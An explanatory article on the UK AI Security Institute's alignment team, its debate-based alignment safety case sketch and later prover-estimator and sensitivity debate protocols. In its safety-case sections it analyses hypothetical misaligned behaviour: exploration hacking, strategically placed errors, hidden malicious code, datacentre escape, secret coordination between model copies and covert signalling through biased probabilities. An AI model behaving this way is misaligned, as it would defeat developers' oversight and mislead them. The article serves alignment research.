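# The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the Alignment Project

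## How the team began and what it set out to do, 2023 to May 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after release, tells policymakers what it finds, and researches how to make the systems safer. One of its teams works on alignment, which here means making AI systems that do not take seriously harmful courses of action on their own, even when they could. In May 2025 that team published a plan for turning alignment into well-defined questions for specialists in older fields, such as complexity theory and game theory. An international fund, the Alignment Project, followed, and in 2026 several of the team's leaders left to found the nonprofit Resolution.

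### Why a government institute took up alignment

In June 2023 the department had a single AI researcher, according to AISI. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that summer and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, in November. *AI Safety Institute* (2024), by the institute's chair, Hogarth, recounts that nine AI companies agreed around the time of the summit to let governments test their next models, and that ministers turned the Taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with what techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes as a stronger focus on security risks. The institute continued to work on alignment. AISI now reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

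Most of the early technical work was testing models, for instance to see whether they could copy themselves or help someone make a weapon or break into a network. In a February 2024 report, Hogarth wrote that the institute wanted to look beyond such evaluations, and he announced Geoffrey Irving as a research director. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started work in April 2024.

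In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two reasons for the move. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI. In his view, every existing method still had to pass some milestone before anyone could rely on it. Most people at AI companies meant well but worked under constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution, so governments had a role in making risks public and helping everyone coordinate. Second, he expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a company's safety team, because technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of the field, especially senior researchers.

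Those are reasons for a technical researcher to advise a government, but not obviously reasons to do alignment research there. Irving at first saw the move as setting technical safety research aside, because he believed that such work fitted better inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026, he called this "a bad take". He wrote that companies do have the advantage when research needs full-scale training runs or complete access to a frontier model's internals, but that habit and some groupthink keep their safety teams within a narrow range of strategies, and independent groups can try others. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver.

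### From safety cases to an alignment team

Before accepting the job, Irving asked what he would work on if AISI already had evaluations covered. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases.

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system should be safe when people use it for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since 1965, and AISI took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard when it announced its work on them in August 2024. The models of 2024 lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control, so a developer could argue that they were safe by using tests to show this. That argument would not work for a model that tests showed to have those abilities. Nobody knew how to write a full safety case for such a model, so AISI proposed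 to write sketches, hypothetical safety cases in which it would guess at the details of a method to show which evidence was missing.

AISI borrowed the term "safety case" from industries that use it somewhat differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers treat a safety case as a justification for a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism seems right about safety cases written for regulators or company boards. It has less force against a sketch meant for planning research, since nobody offers the sketch as grounds for deploying anything.

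AISI's list of publications includes a November 2024 template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, February 2025) described how developers could use safety cases to put their own safety policies into practice. This earlier work mostly concerned what a model cannot do, or what the controls around it would stop. A more capable model instead needs an alignment safety case, which is an argument that it would not try to cause serious harm even though it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presented the first detailed sketch of one.

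Irving had started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived, and AISI later split it into several teams. In *Reflections on AISI*, he explains the split by saying that the work changes with how far off a risk is. AISI can try to break defences that companies have already deployed, such as those against people misusing models for biological weapons. When it began research on control, meaning ways to contain a model that may be misaligned, no developer had such measures in place, so researchers had to simulate the defences before attacking them. Irving describes alignment as "subtler still".

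AISI had an alignment team by April 2025. Pfau (2025) introduced it to an audience as new in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Irving was its scientific lead, and moved from research director to Chief Scientist during his time at AISI. Benjamin Hilton was Head of Alignment, according to Hilton's Alignment Forum profile in about September 2025, and had previously worked at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Jacob Pfau was a research scientist at AISI and a doctoral student at New York University, according to *Jacob Pfau*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Marie Davidsen Buhl was affiliated with AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI in May 2025.

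### Debate and its weak point

The team began with scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate training feedback on work that is too hard for humans to judge directly. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers. If a model writes a research plan that no human can properly assess, the reward goes to whatever looks good to the assessor, even though the plan may be flawed.

One proposed solution dates from Irving's time at OpenAI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the judge's passport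 won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide from the points raised, without a complete comparison of the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three researchers treated as something to test in each setting.

They compared the game with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for its best reply. The novice can then ask the first copy to answer that reply, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. Whether the original move was good depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but if both players are strong, one path through the tree is evidence about the whole.

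Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea more exact. It represents the human as a procedure H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, the theorists' usual stand-in for "feasible". If H answers a question q alone, it can settle only problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer x and H only checks it, the condition for "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts", and the class grows to NP. If an opponent can then object with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has an answer that survives every objection. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes.

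Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number x, and how many are below x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false. Bob says which half is wrong. Alice then splits that half again, and they repeat the process until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

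But Bob has to know which half Alice lied about, and finding out may require counting an enormous number of primes. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called such results only analogies. The results show that a weak judge does not by itself severely limit what debate can teach, but they leave open whether real models, with limited time, could play well enough.

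The experimental evidence was also thin. In the 2018 trial, an image classifier acted as judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns revealing them. In later experiments with human and AI debaters, debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but Buhl and colleagues noted that the gains had not carried over to cases where the debaters and the judge had about the same information. Overseeing a system cleverer than its judge may be more like those cases.

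The more damaging result came from debates between humans, many about physics problems, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In an obfuscated argument like this, both sides know there is a flaw but can't feasibly locate it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the standard illustration, which is about testing whether a number is prime. In it, x is the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime without finding its factors. Finding them is thought to be infeasible, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on that. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Bob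 has run the test, so he knows that at least one assertion is false, but he would have to factor x to say which. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range where Alice is right, and she wins.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why his test is easy to check and Alice's claim is not. The physics debates worried them more. In those, a debater would defend an answer with a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and then repeat the step. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible falsehoods to build on. An honest argument can be just as long and fragile, and in both cases the judge hears one debater say that an error is unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere.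 Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate, and that a judge could trust only arguments small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

A debate protocol can avoid obfuscated arguments by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. In the protocol behind *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps a human could check, Bob points to one bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. The honest debater then needs little more computation than the original problem required. But a model may reach its answer by a learned shortcut, and an argument in steps a human could check may be far too long for it to write. Narrowing would shorten the task, but it would allow obfuscated arguments again. When the alignment team drew up its plans, a group led by Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind was working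 on a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, that might avoid both problems.

### The May 2025 agenda

AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025. The alignment section starts from the position that no known method reliably prevents sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. It mainly proposes a way of organising research. The team would take a promising alignment method and write a safety case sketch for it, as if the method had worked. Where evidence was missing, the team would try to restate the gap as a problem in an established field. It would then look for people with the right expertise, most of whom were not working on alignment, and fund them.

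Pfau's talk two weeks earlier shows how one such gap appears. The sketch's top claim is that a model is safe to use on some range of problems. For debate, that requires a game in which the best strategy is honest, and evidence that training has led the model to that strategy. The model might have avoided some strategies during training so that they would never be reinforced, a failure called exploration hacking. Ruling this out can be framed as a problem in learning theory, the mathematics of what training procedures converge to, and people can work on it before anyone has perfected debate. The sketch that the team published that spring rests on four main claims and reveals several more such gaps.

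The team argued that working this way would help researchers coordinate. Which alignment problem most needs solving depends on what everyone else is doing, the dependencies are hard to see, and researchers drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test. A map of the whole argument would let many groups work in parallel, and the team thought there were already enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many theorists. The approach assumes that the solutions will fit together, and it depends heavily on the sketch being right about which problems matter.

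The team chose honesty as its first target. A dishonest system could conceal the information people need to keep it safe, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. Honest systems would also be useful, because people could ask one whether a plan was likely to cause harm, or have it do further alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty also seemed easier to specify than other parts of alignment, since researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes check it. AISI acknowledged that an honest AI doing research could still be wrong, so honesty alone would not be enough to trust automated research.

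The other choice was to aim for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process reaches a stated property if it gets enough resources, such as data, training time and model capacity. Pfau placed this approach between relying on experiments alone and full formal verification. Experiments can test a model only on the cases that someone thought to include, and a future model may meet others. Full formal verification would prove that a particular model obeys a specification on every possible input, for example that it never writes code with a hidden back door, but this looked too hard for systems of realistic size. With an asymptotic guarantee, researchers would prove that a fully trained model has the property, then gather evidence that training has reached that point.

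Such a safety case would therefore still depend heavily on evidence, and the team said it was far from having one. Even a successful proof would usually allow some small rate of error, ε. Learning theory normally treats such errors as random, but a capable model with harmful goals could choose where to make them, which is much worse.

When the team explained the agenda on an online forum, one reader doubted that debate would work but was pleased that the search had led to subproblems that would be useful under other approaches. The team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. It added that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the whole problem, which was encouraging because that part might be tractable. Some subproblems are more independent of debate than others. Exploration hacking is a concern for any method that trains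 a model against a reward, but a theorem about the rules of one debate protocol is worth little if nobody uses debate.

The team wanted protocols that could withstand systematic human error, and the same reader asked which errors would not count as systematic once the model of human judgement was detailed enough. He suggested that some notions might be too large to formalise first and apply afterwards. The team responded with a narrower aim, which was to assume that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and to design the debate to detect when the choice of those questions could reverse the answer and then report uncertainty. The team acknowledged that this still requires a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their mistakes are unbiased.

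## The safety case sketch based on debate, May 2025

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch for a hypothetical language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. They assumed it would be better than human researchers, though not extremely so. It would get only technical questions, such as how a program that lets a model operate a computer should store earlier context. A person in 2025 would need 5 to 15 days for a task like this, not counting computing time. Buhl and colleagues excluded questions that call for value judgements, and expected human judges to have fewer systematic biases about the technical ones.

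The company runs two copies of the model. One copy, the oracle, discusses research directions with developers. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it uses the machines however it likes for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The detailed argument covers only the agent. The oracle would need its own, because it could do harm in other ways, such as by manipulating staff or giving them misleading advice. A complete safety case would also have to show that the two copies could not secretly coordinate.

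### The strategy and the cost of mistakes

The strategy has four steps. The company chooses a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. It trains the model through debate, gathers evidence that the model did not hold back during training, and then keeps training it while it is in use.

Buhl and colleagues took their definition of low stakes from Paul Christiano, who measures how much value the system loses over T decisions compared with an aligned one. In his definition, ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the company can retrain the model on what has just happened. The stakes are low if ρk, roughly the damage that the model can do before it is retrained, is small compared with everything at stake. If the training reward were perfect, the total loss would be at most O(ρk√T), where O means "up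 to a constant factor". This loss arises because the model does badly for a while when new kinds of question arrive, and then learns. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Debate would give an imperfect reward. If a fully trained model still makes errors in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term counts each of the ε′T errors at the maximum cost ρ, and more training on the same reward does not remove this term.

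As a made-up example, suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.01, ignoring the constant factor. After 10,000 decisions, adapting contributes up to 1,000 to the total and the remaining errors up to 100. After a million decisions, each contributes up to 10,000. After 100 million, adapting contributes up to 100,000 and the remaining errors up to a million. So if the company uses the system for long enough, keeping the total low depends almost entirely on keeping ε′ and ρ small.

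The √T term may also not hold for neural networks. The standard proof requires a convex problem, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and UK AISI acknowledged this limit of learning theory when it explained its agenda.

### Did training find the best strategy?

The argument rests on four key claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. In such an equilibrium, neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, meaning any other way of playing across all debates.

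Realistic models must be able to reach such an equilibrium. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. Buhl and colleagues wanted a proof that the estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. The developer would then have to show that training had levelled off, which is fairly easy because the reward stops rising and the outputs look reasonable.

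Showing that training levelled off in the right place is much harder, and the sketch's evidence for it is weak. Computers can quickly solve a related type of game, in which one player commits to a move before the other, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. Debate is far too big for that. A model may also reach a correct answer through learned intuition but need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it.

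Buhl and colleagues thought the main way training could go wrong was exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would be rewarded. They called this "mostly a hunch" and left the evidence for it blank. Training might also get stuck on a mediocre strategy, or the model might deliberately steer its own training, though they assumed an only slightly superhuman system couldn't do this.

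The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much reward. This avoids having to define scheming or read the model's intentions. If one debater keeps quiet about a flaw to help the other, it gives up the reward for pointing the flaw out, and in principle developers can look for that missing reward. They could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score holds up, it probably wasn't holding back. They could also take the best of many answers from a trusted model to roughly estimate how much a model should improve with more training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expected that developers would also need new methods for looking inside the network. They considered it a major gap that nobody knew how to get a robust guarantee.

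A reader of Buhl and colleagues' forum version thought this gap contained most of the alignment problem. Suppose a model knows a password that the judge could check. Stating it would win the debate, but trial and error would never find it. A guarantee that covered this case would also guarantee that the model tells people anything it knows that they can verify. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers would struggle to tell when the debaters were good enough. This seems right if the guarantee must cover the worst case. The sketch needs less, because a low-stakes setting can tolerate a few withheld secrets, and the same reader thought handling some cases at some levels of capability was very doable.

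### Does the best strategy give correct answers?

The second claim is that a system in equilibrium makes errors in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Developers cannot check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with M, an imaginary computation that would take far too much computing power to run.

M generates every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and has a simulated human judge decide every path through the tree. If each claim had ten subclaims and the tree were six levels deep, M would need a million judgements. A debate follows only one path, so it needs only one judgement. If both debaters are strong, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree, as in the comparison with Go.

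The claim then splits into two subclaims. The first is that debate gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of M, since training only gets close to equilibrium. The second is that M is right about most questions even when slightly perturbed.

Debate may fail to match M when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither debater can feasibly find. M would find the flaw by expanding every branch. Buhl and colleagues relied on a still unpublished proof about prover-estimator debate to address this problem.

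Whether M itself finds the truth is a separate question, and they listed several reasons to doubt that it does. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. A false claim can also look sound if a debater uses a word with different meanings in different subclaims. Each judge sees only the end of one path, so M might not detect the switch. Prover-estimator debate cannot detect it, unlike protocols with cross-examination.

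M also depends on its judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Developers could run trial debates in a subject like mathematics, where they can check the verdicts, though good judgement there might not carry over to other subjects. The simulated judge might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. On the forum, one reader worried that debates would make judges consider unfamiliar questions, where people reason slowly and accept bad arguments. A member of the team broadly agreed, and accepted that the method would not be competitive if people needed AI advice on too many such questions.

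The last condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that this condition holds. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so a lack of stability would make the system less useful but not less safe.

### Does the error rate hold during use?

The third claim is that the model's error rate in use stays below ε, a limit slightly higher than ε′. The rate could rise after training if the model meets new kinds of question, or if it had behaved well only because it was being trained. To keep the rate below ε, the developer puts every answer and action through debate and retrains the model every k steps with the same reward. The developer would have to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

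The company also trains another version of the model to check the finished research paper. It runs n debates about the paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. How much this helps depends on why a debate would pass a bad paper. If a bad paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates were independent, it would have a one in a thousand chance of passing three, but a paper with a flaw that human judges reliably overlook would pass every time.

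All of this assumes that the training goes ahead as planned. The agent has free use of the datacentre where it works, and it might interfere with the training or the resets.

### Are the remaining errors tolerable?

The fourth claim is that an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues considered three kinds of harm: false research, malicious code hidden in what leaves the datacentre, and escape. They worked through only the first. They could not tell which errors the judges would miss, so they assumed the system would use every error to do as much harm as possible. The setting is still safe if serious harm requires at least Z bad actions and the agent can't take that many in one run.

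To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a run has 200 actions, ε is 0.01 and Z is 10. The expected number of errors per run is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 4 in 100,000, or about once in 34 years at two runs a day. But the result is very sensitive to Z. If five bad actions were enough, the chance would be about 5 in 100. Buhl and colleagues noted that a system which keeps learning during use might find ways to do harm in fewer steps.

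The result is very different if the system can choose where its errors fall. Over 1,000 runs it takes 200,000 actions, so an average error rate of 1% allows 2,000 errors. The system could make ten errors in each of 200 runs and none in the other 800, which would keep the average at 1% but make one run in five harmful.

Runs that can build on each other are a further problem, because two bad actions per run would add up to ten after five runs. The argument therefore needs isolated runs, with a reset that removes anything one run could leave for the next. But isolation does not make the errors independent. An agent with no memory of other runs could still decide at random to misbehave in one run out of five. Buhl and colleagues listed a related objection, that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. A bound on the average over many runs is therefore too weak, and the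 developer needs one that holds within each run.

Counting errors also misses harm done with true statements. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that a paper could mislead without containing anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed this possibility mathematically in an earlier debate protocol, where one debater reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so a debater can bias its reports slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount conveyed grows with the square of the bias and in proportion to the number of rounds, while a small bias leaves the debater's chance of winning unchanged. Checking for the same bias across several rounds reduces how much a debater can convey but gives the judge more work. The result is for a theoretical model of a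 different protocol, and conveying extra information is not always harmful, but it is a clear case where a bound on wrong answers does not limit everything a debater can do.

### The verdict and high-stakes uses

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". On the forum, one of them agreed with a critic that the fourth claim was the weakest part, and said they had put too little emphasis on the chance that the safeguards around the system would fail. They had spent less time on this claim because they eventually wanted to cover high-stakes uses, where the argument would look quite different.

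In a high-stakes use, a few bad actions can cause unacceptable harm, so the fourth claim is false by definition. The third claim also fails, because retraining corrects a model after it has made mistakes, and the first few mistakes may already have caused unacceptable harm. Developers would instead need to know in advance that the model will not behave differently once it is in use.

Buhl and colleagues suggested two ways to extend the argument, but were far from confident in either. First, the company could apply something like the continued training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them, and generate many candidates to reduce the risk further. Second, the methods for ruling out exploration hacking might also reveal the situations in which a model would behave badly, which developers could then train on beforehand. They also thought some very important uses might be low-stakes,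 such as having an early, carefully contained system do the alignment research needed for its successors.

They also hoped that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. That works only if the arguments fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques on this point and finds that the ones that are easy to implement, including ordinary training on human feedback, share almost all their failure modes. Debate does better, and combining it with representation engineering, which works on a model's internal representations, would in theory prevent almost all the failures considered, if the two are compatible. However, all but one of the techniques reviewed may fail to generalise from training to new situations, and adding more of them would not obviously fix that.

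### The criticism from safety engineering

In March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York published *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticised the whole literature on alignment safety cases. AI researchers often justify safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argued that this record is irrelevant if researchers borrow the name without the methods. Safety engineers list the hazards, remove the ones they can, make the rest less likely or less severe, and document the remaining risk, which someone must take responsibility for accepting. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

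Some people at AI companies share the concern about the name. The AI company Anthropic used the weaker term "risk report" for its roughly 60-page assessment of sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explained that this was because "safety case" implies, in other fields, rigorous methods based on decades of experience, which AI safety does not yet have.

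The debate sketch, which the York researchers cite only in passing, mostly avoids their criticism that alignment safety cases judge finished systems. Three of its four claims are about how the company trains the model before and during use. Buhl and colleagues also wrote that they based the argument on how the system works partly because other industries had learned that safety cases should be built that way.

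The complaint about hazards is more convincing. The sketch names three kinds of harm, works through one, and leaves it to future experts to confirm that there are no others. It barely covers the people and procedures that keep the datacentre isolated, although the low-stakes claim depends on them. It also has no process for deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable, or who should accept it. A company that wanted to run the system would have to answer these questions, and better debate protocols would not help.

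## Work on the gaps in the argument, June 2025 to 2026

The safety case sketch depended on an unpublished proof about a form of debate that could handle obfuscated arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras released the proof in June 2025. Its main theorem was wrong as stated, and a corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. The alignment team described several of the sketch's other gaps in short posts on open problems, and most of those problems remain unsolved.

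### How prover-estimator debate works

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which of Alice's subclaims to attack, and he lost if he couldn't find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made Alice do the searching instead. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, must then show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can find the flaw in her argument, she can't show that his estimates are wrong, and she earns almost nothing.

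Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice says whether his number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. A rule agreed in advance combines the subclaims into an answer, so Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the original question, which may differ from the one he gave before. Alice then picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the question. After d rounds of splitting, they reach a question a human can judge directly.

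Alice earns rewards by catching Bob's inconsistencies. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and she says that is too high. If his estimates for the subclaims imply 0.6, she gains 0.3 and he loses 0.3. If she had said 0.9 was too low, she would have lost 0.3. These gains and losses grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round. If Bob starts with a lie, he must either switch to the truth at some point or keep lying until the human judge contradicts him. In both cases, an honest Alice can earn a reward large enough to outweigh her earlier losses. She also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

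### The theorem and its correction

One of the theorem's two parts, completeness, is the guarantee for an honest Alice. Suppose she can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and her way of splitting the question is stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.

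Soundness, which does not require stability, limits a dishonest Alice's payoff. For any strategy she chooses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore gets little more than 60% of the honest payoff.

Stability limits how much small doubts can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Bob would therefore have to lower his estimates for the favourable studies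 by a quarter on average to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

The earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given how others turn out), which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken alone).

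The difference matters, for example, in an argument whose conclusion holds only if all 100 of its subclaims are true. Suppose Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and he has no idea which. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of 0.99, but the conclusion has a probability of zero. If the doubts were independent, the conclusion's probability would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The conditional probabilities are very different from the marginal ones, because if the first 99 subclaims are true, the last must be false. By the corrected definition, Bob has changed each estimate by only 0.01 but completely reversed the conclusion, so the argument is stable only if ρ is at least 100.

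If one of the 100 subclaims is false and Alice can't find it, she picks one and says that 0.99 is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she earns nothing on average. If all 100 are true, she gains 0.01 every time, because each estimate is almost right. With one round of splitting and ρ set to 4, an honest Alice with a stable argument would earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. Both payoffs fall far short of that, so the protocol rejects the true argument along with the false one.

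The developer could accept the true argument by setting ρ to 100. But the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like ρ^d, so the protocol would then be no better than picking subclaims at random and checking them. A useful protocol therefore has to reject arguments in which everything depends on every step, even when they are true.

The theorem proves that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. The proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on his size also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so in general each split has to be small.

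The equilibrium guarantee has even stricter requirements. It applies when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds, and it puts her error rate below 5ε. The conditions on stability and on Alice's knowledge can each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 0.01, that is about two questions in a million.

No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, while conclusions from noisy evidence often do not. Debaters might therefore prove the mathematical parts of an argument in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

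Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it solved her problem. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she commented that the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, was a bit misleading. She had always wanted a way to tell good long arguments from bad ones, and a protocol can be safe without providing one if it ignores anything that might be obfuscated. Her objection still applies to the corrected version of the paper, which keeps the title but describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

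### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice splits the question into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds the limit set by ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

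Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because he can pick a subclaim at random. In an example like the drug one, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the sources she counts as favourable must be false, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding one. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, five rounds and ρ at 4, that minimum is one in 1,024, whereas checking the whole tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Repeating the debate some thousands of times would make Bob very likely to catch the lie. But if Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 sources support her, one mistake could reverse the result, so she loses.

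This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

They also proved that if the best way of splitting a question has sensitivity ρ at each step, any protocol that treats the human as a black box that answers questions needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to settle it reliably. All earlier theory of debate had treated the human this way. So better rules alone can't make the argument with 100 necessary subclaims workable. Researchers would have to use something about how people reach their judgements, or find a different argument for the same conclusion.

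### When the judge is wrong

These theorems assume the human judge's answers are correct. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* works out how a debate could rely on the team's weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most some fraction ε of questions. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions as unreliable. If the debate ends on a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

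The fraction depends on which set of questions it is measured over. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer debates towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that debates produce, but would then have to assume people are reliable on those.

Bob's rule may also be far too large to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff answers whether to reject each question, and resetting him after every answer keeps him consistent. Sampling ordinary questions shows whether he rejects too many. This is difficult because Cliff has to have worked out much of the debate in advance.

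One reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could give better answers to compare against, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a bit. The second method finds how high ε can go before the system stops working, which is little evidence of how often people are wrong. The reader also worried that everything relevant to one question might be a tiny fraction of all questions, so that Bob could reject all of it. This seems a serious problem if the collection is broad, which is another reason the choice of collection matters so much.

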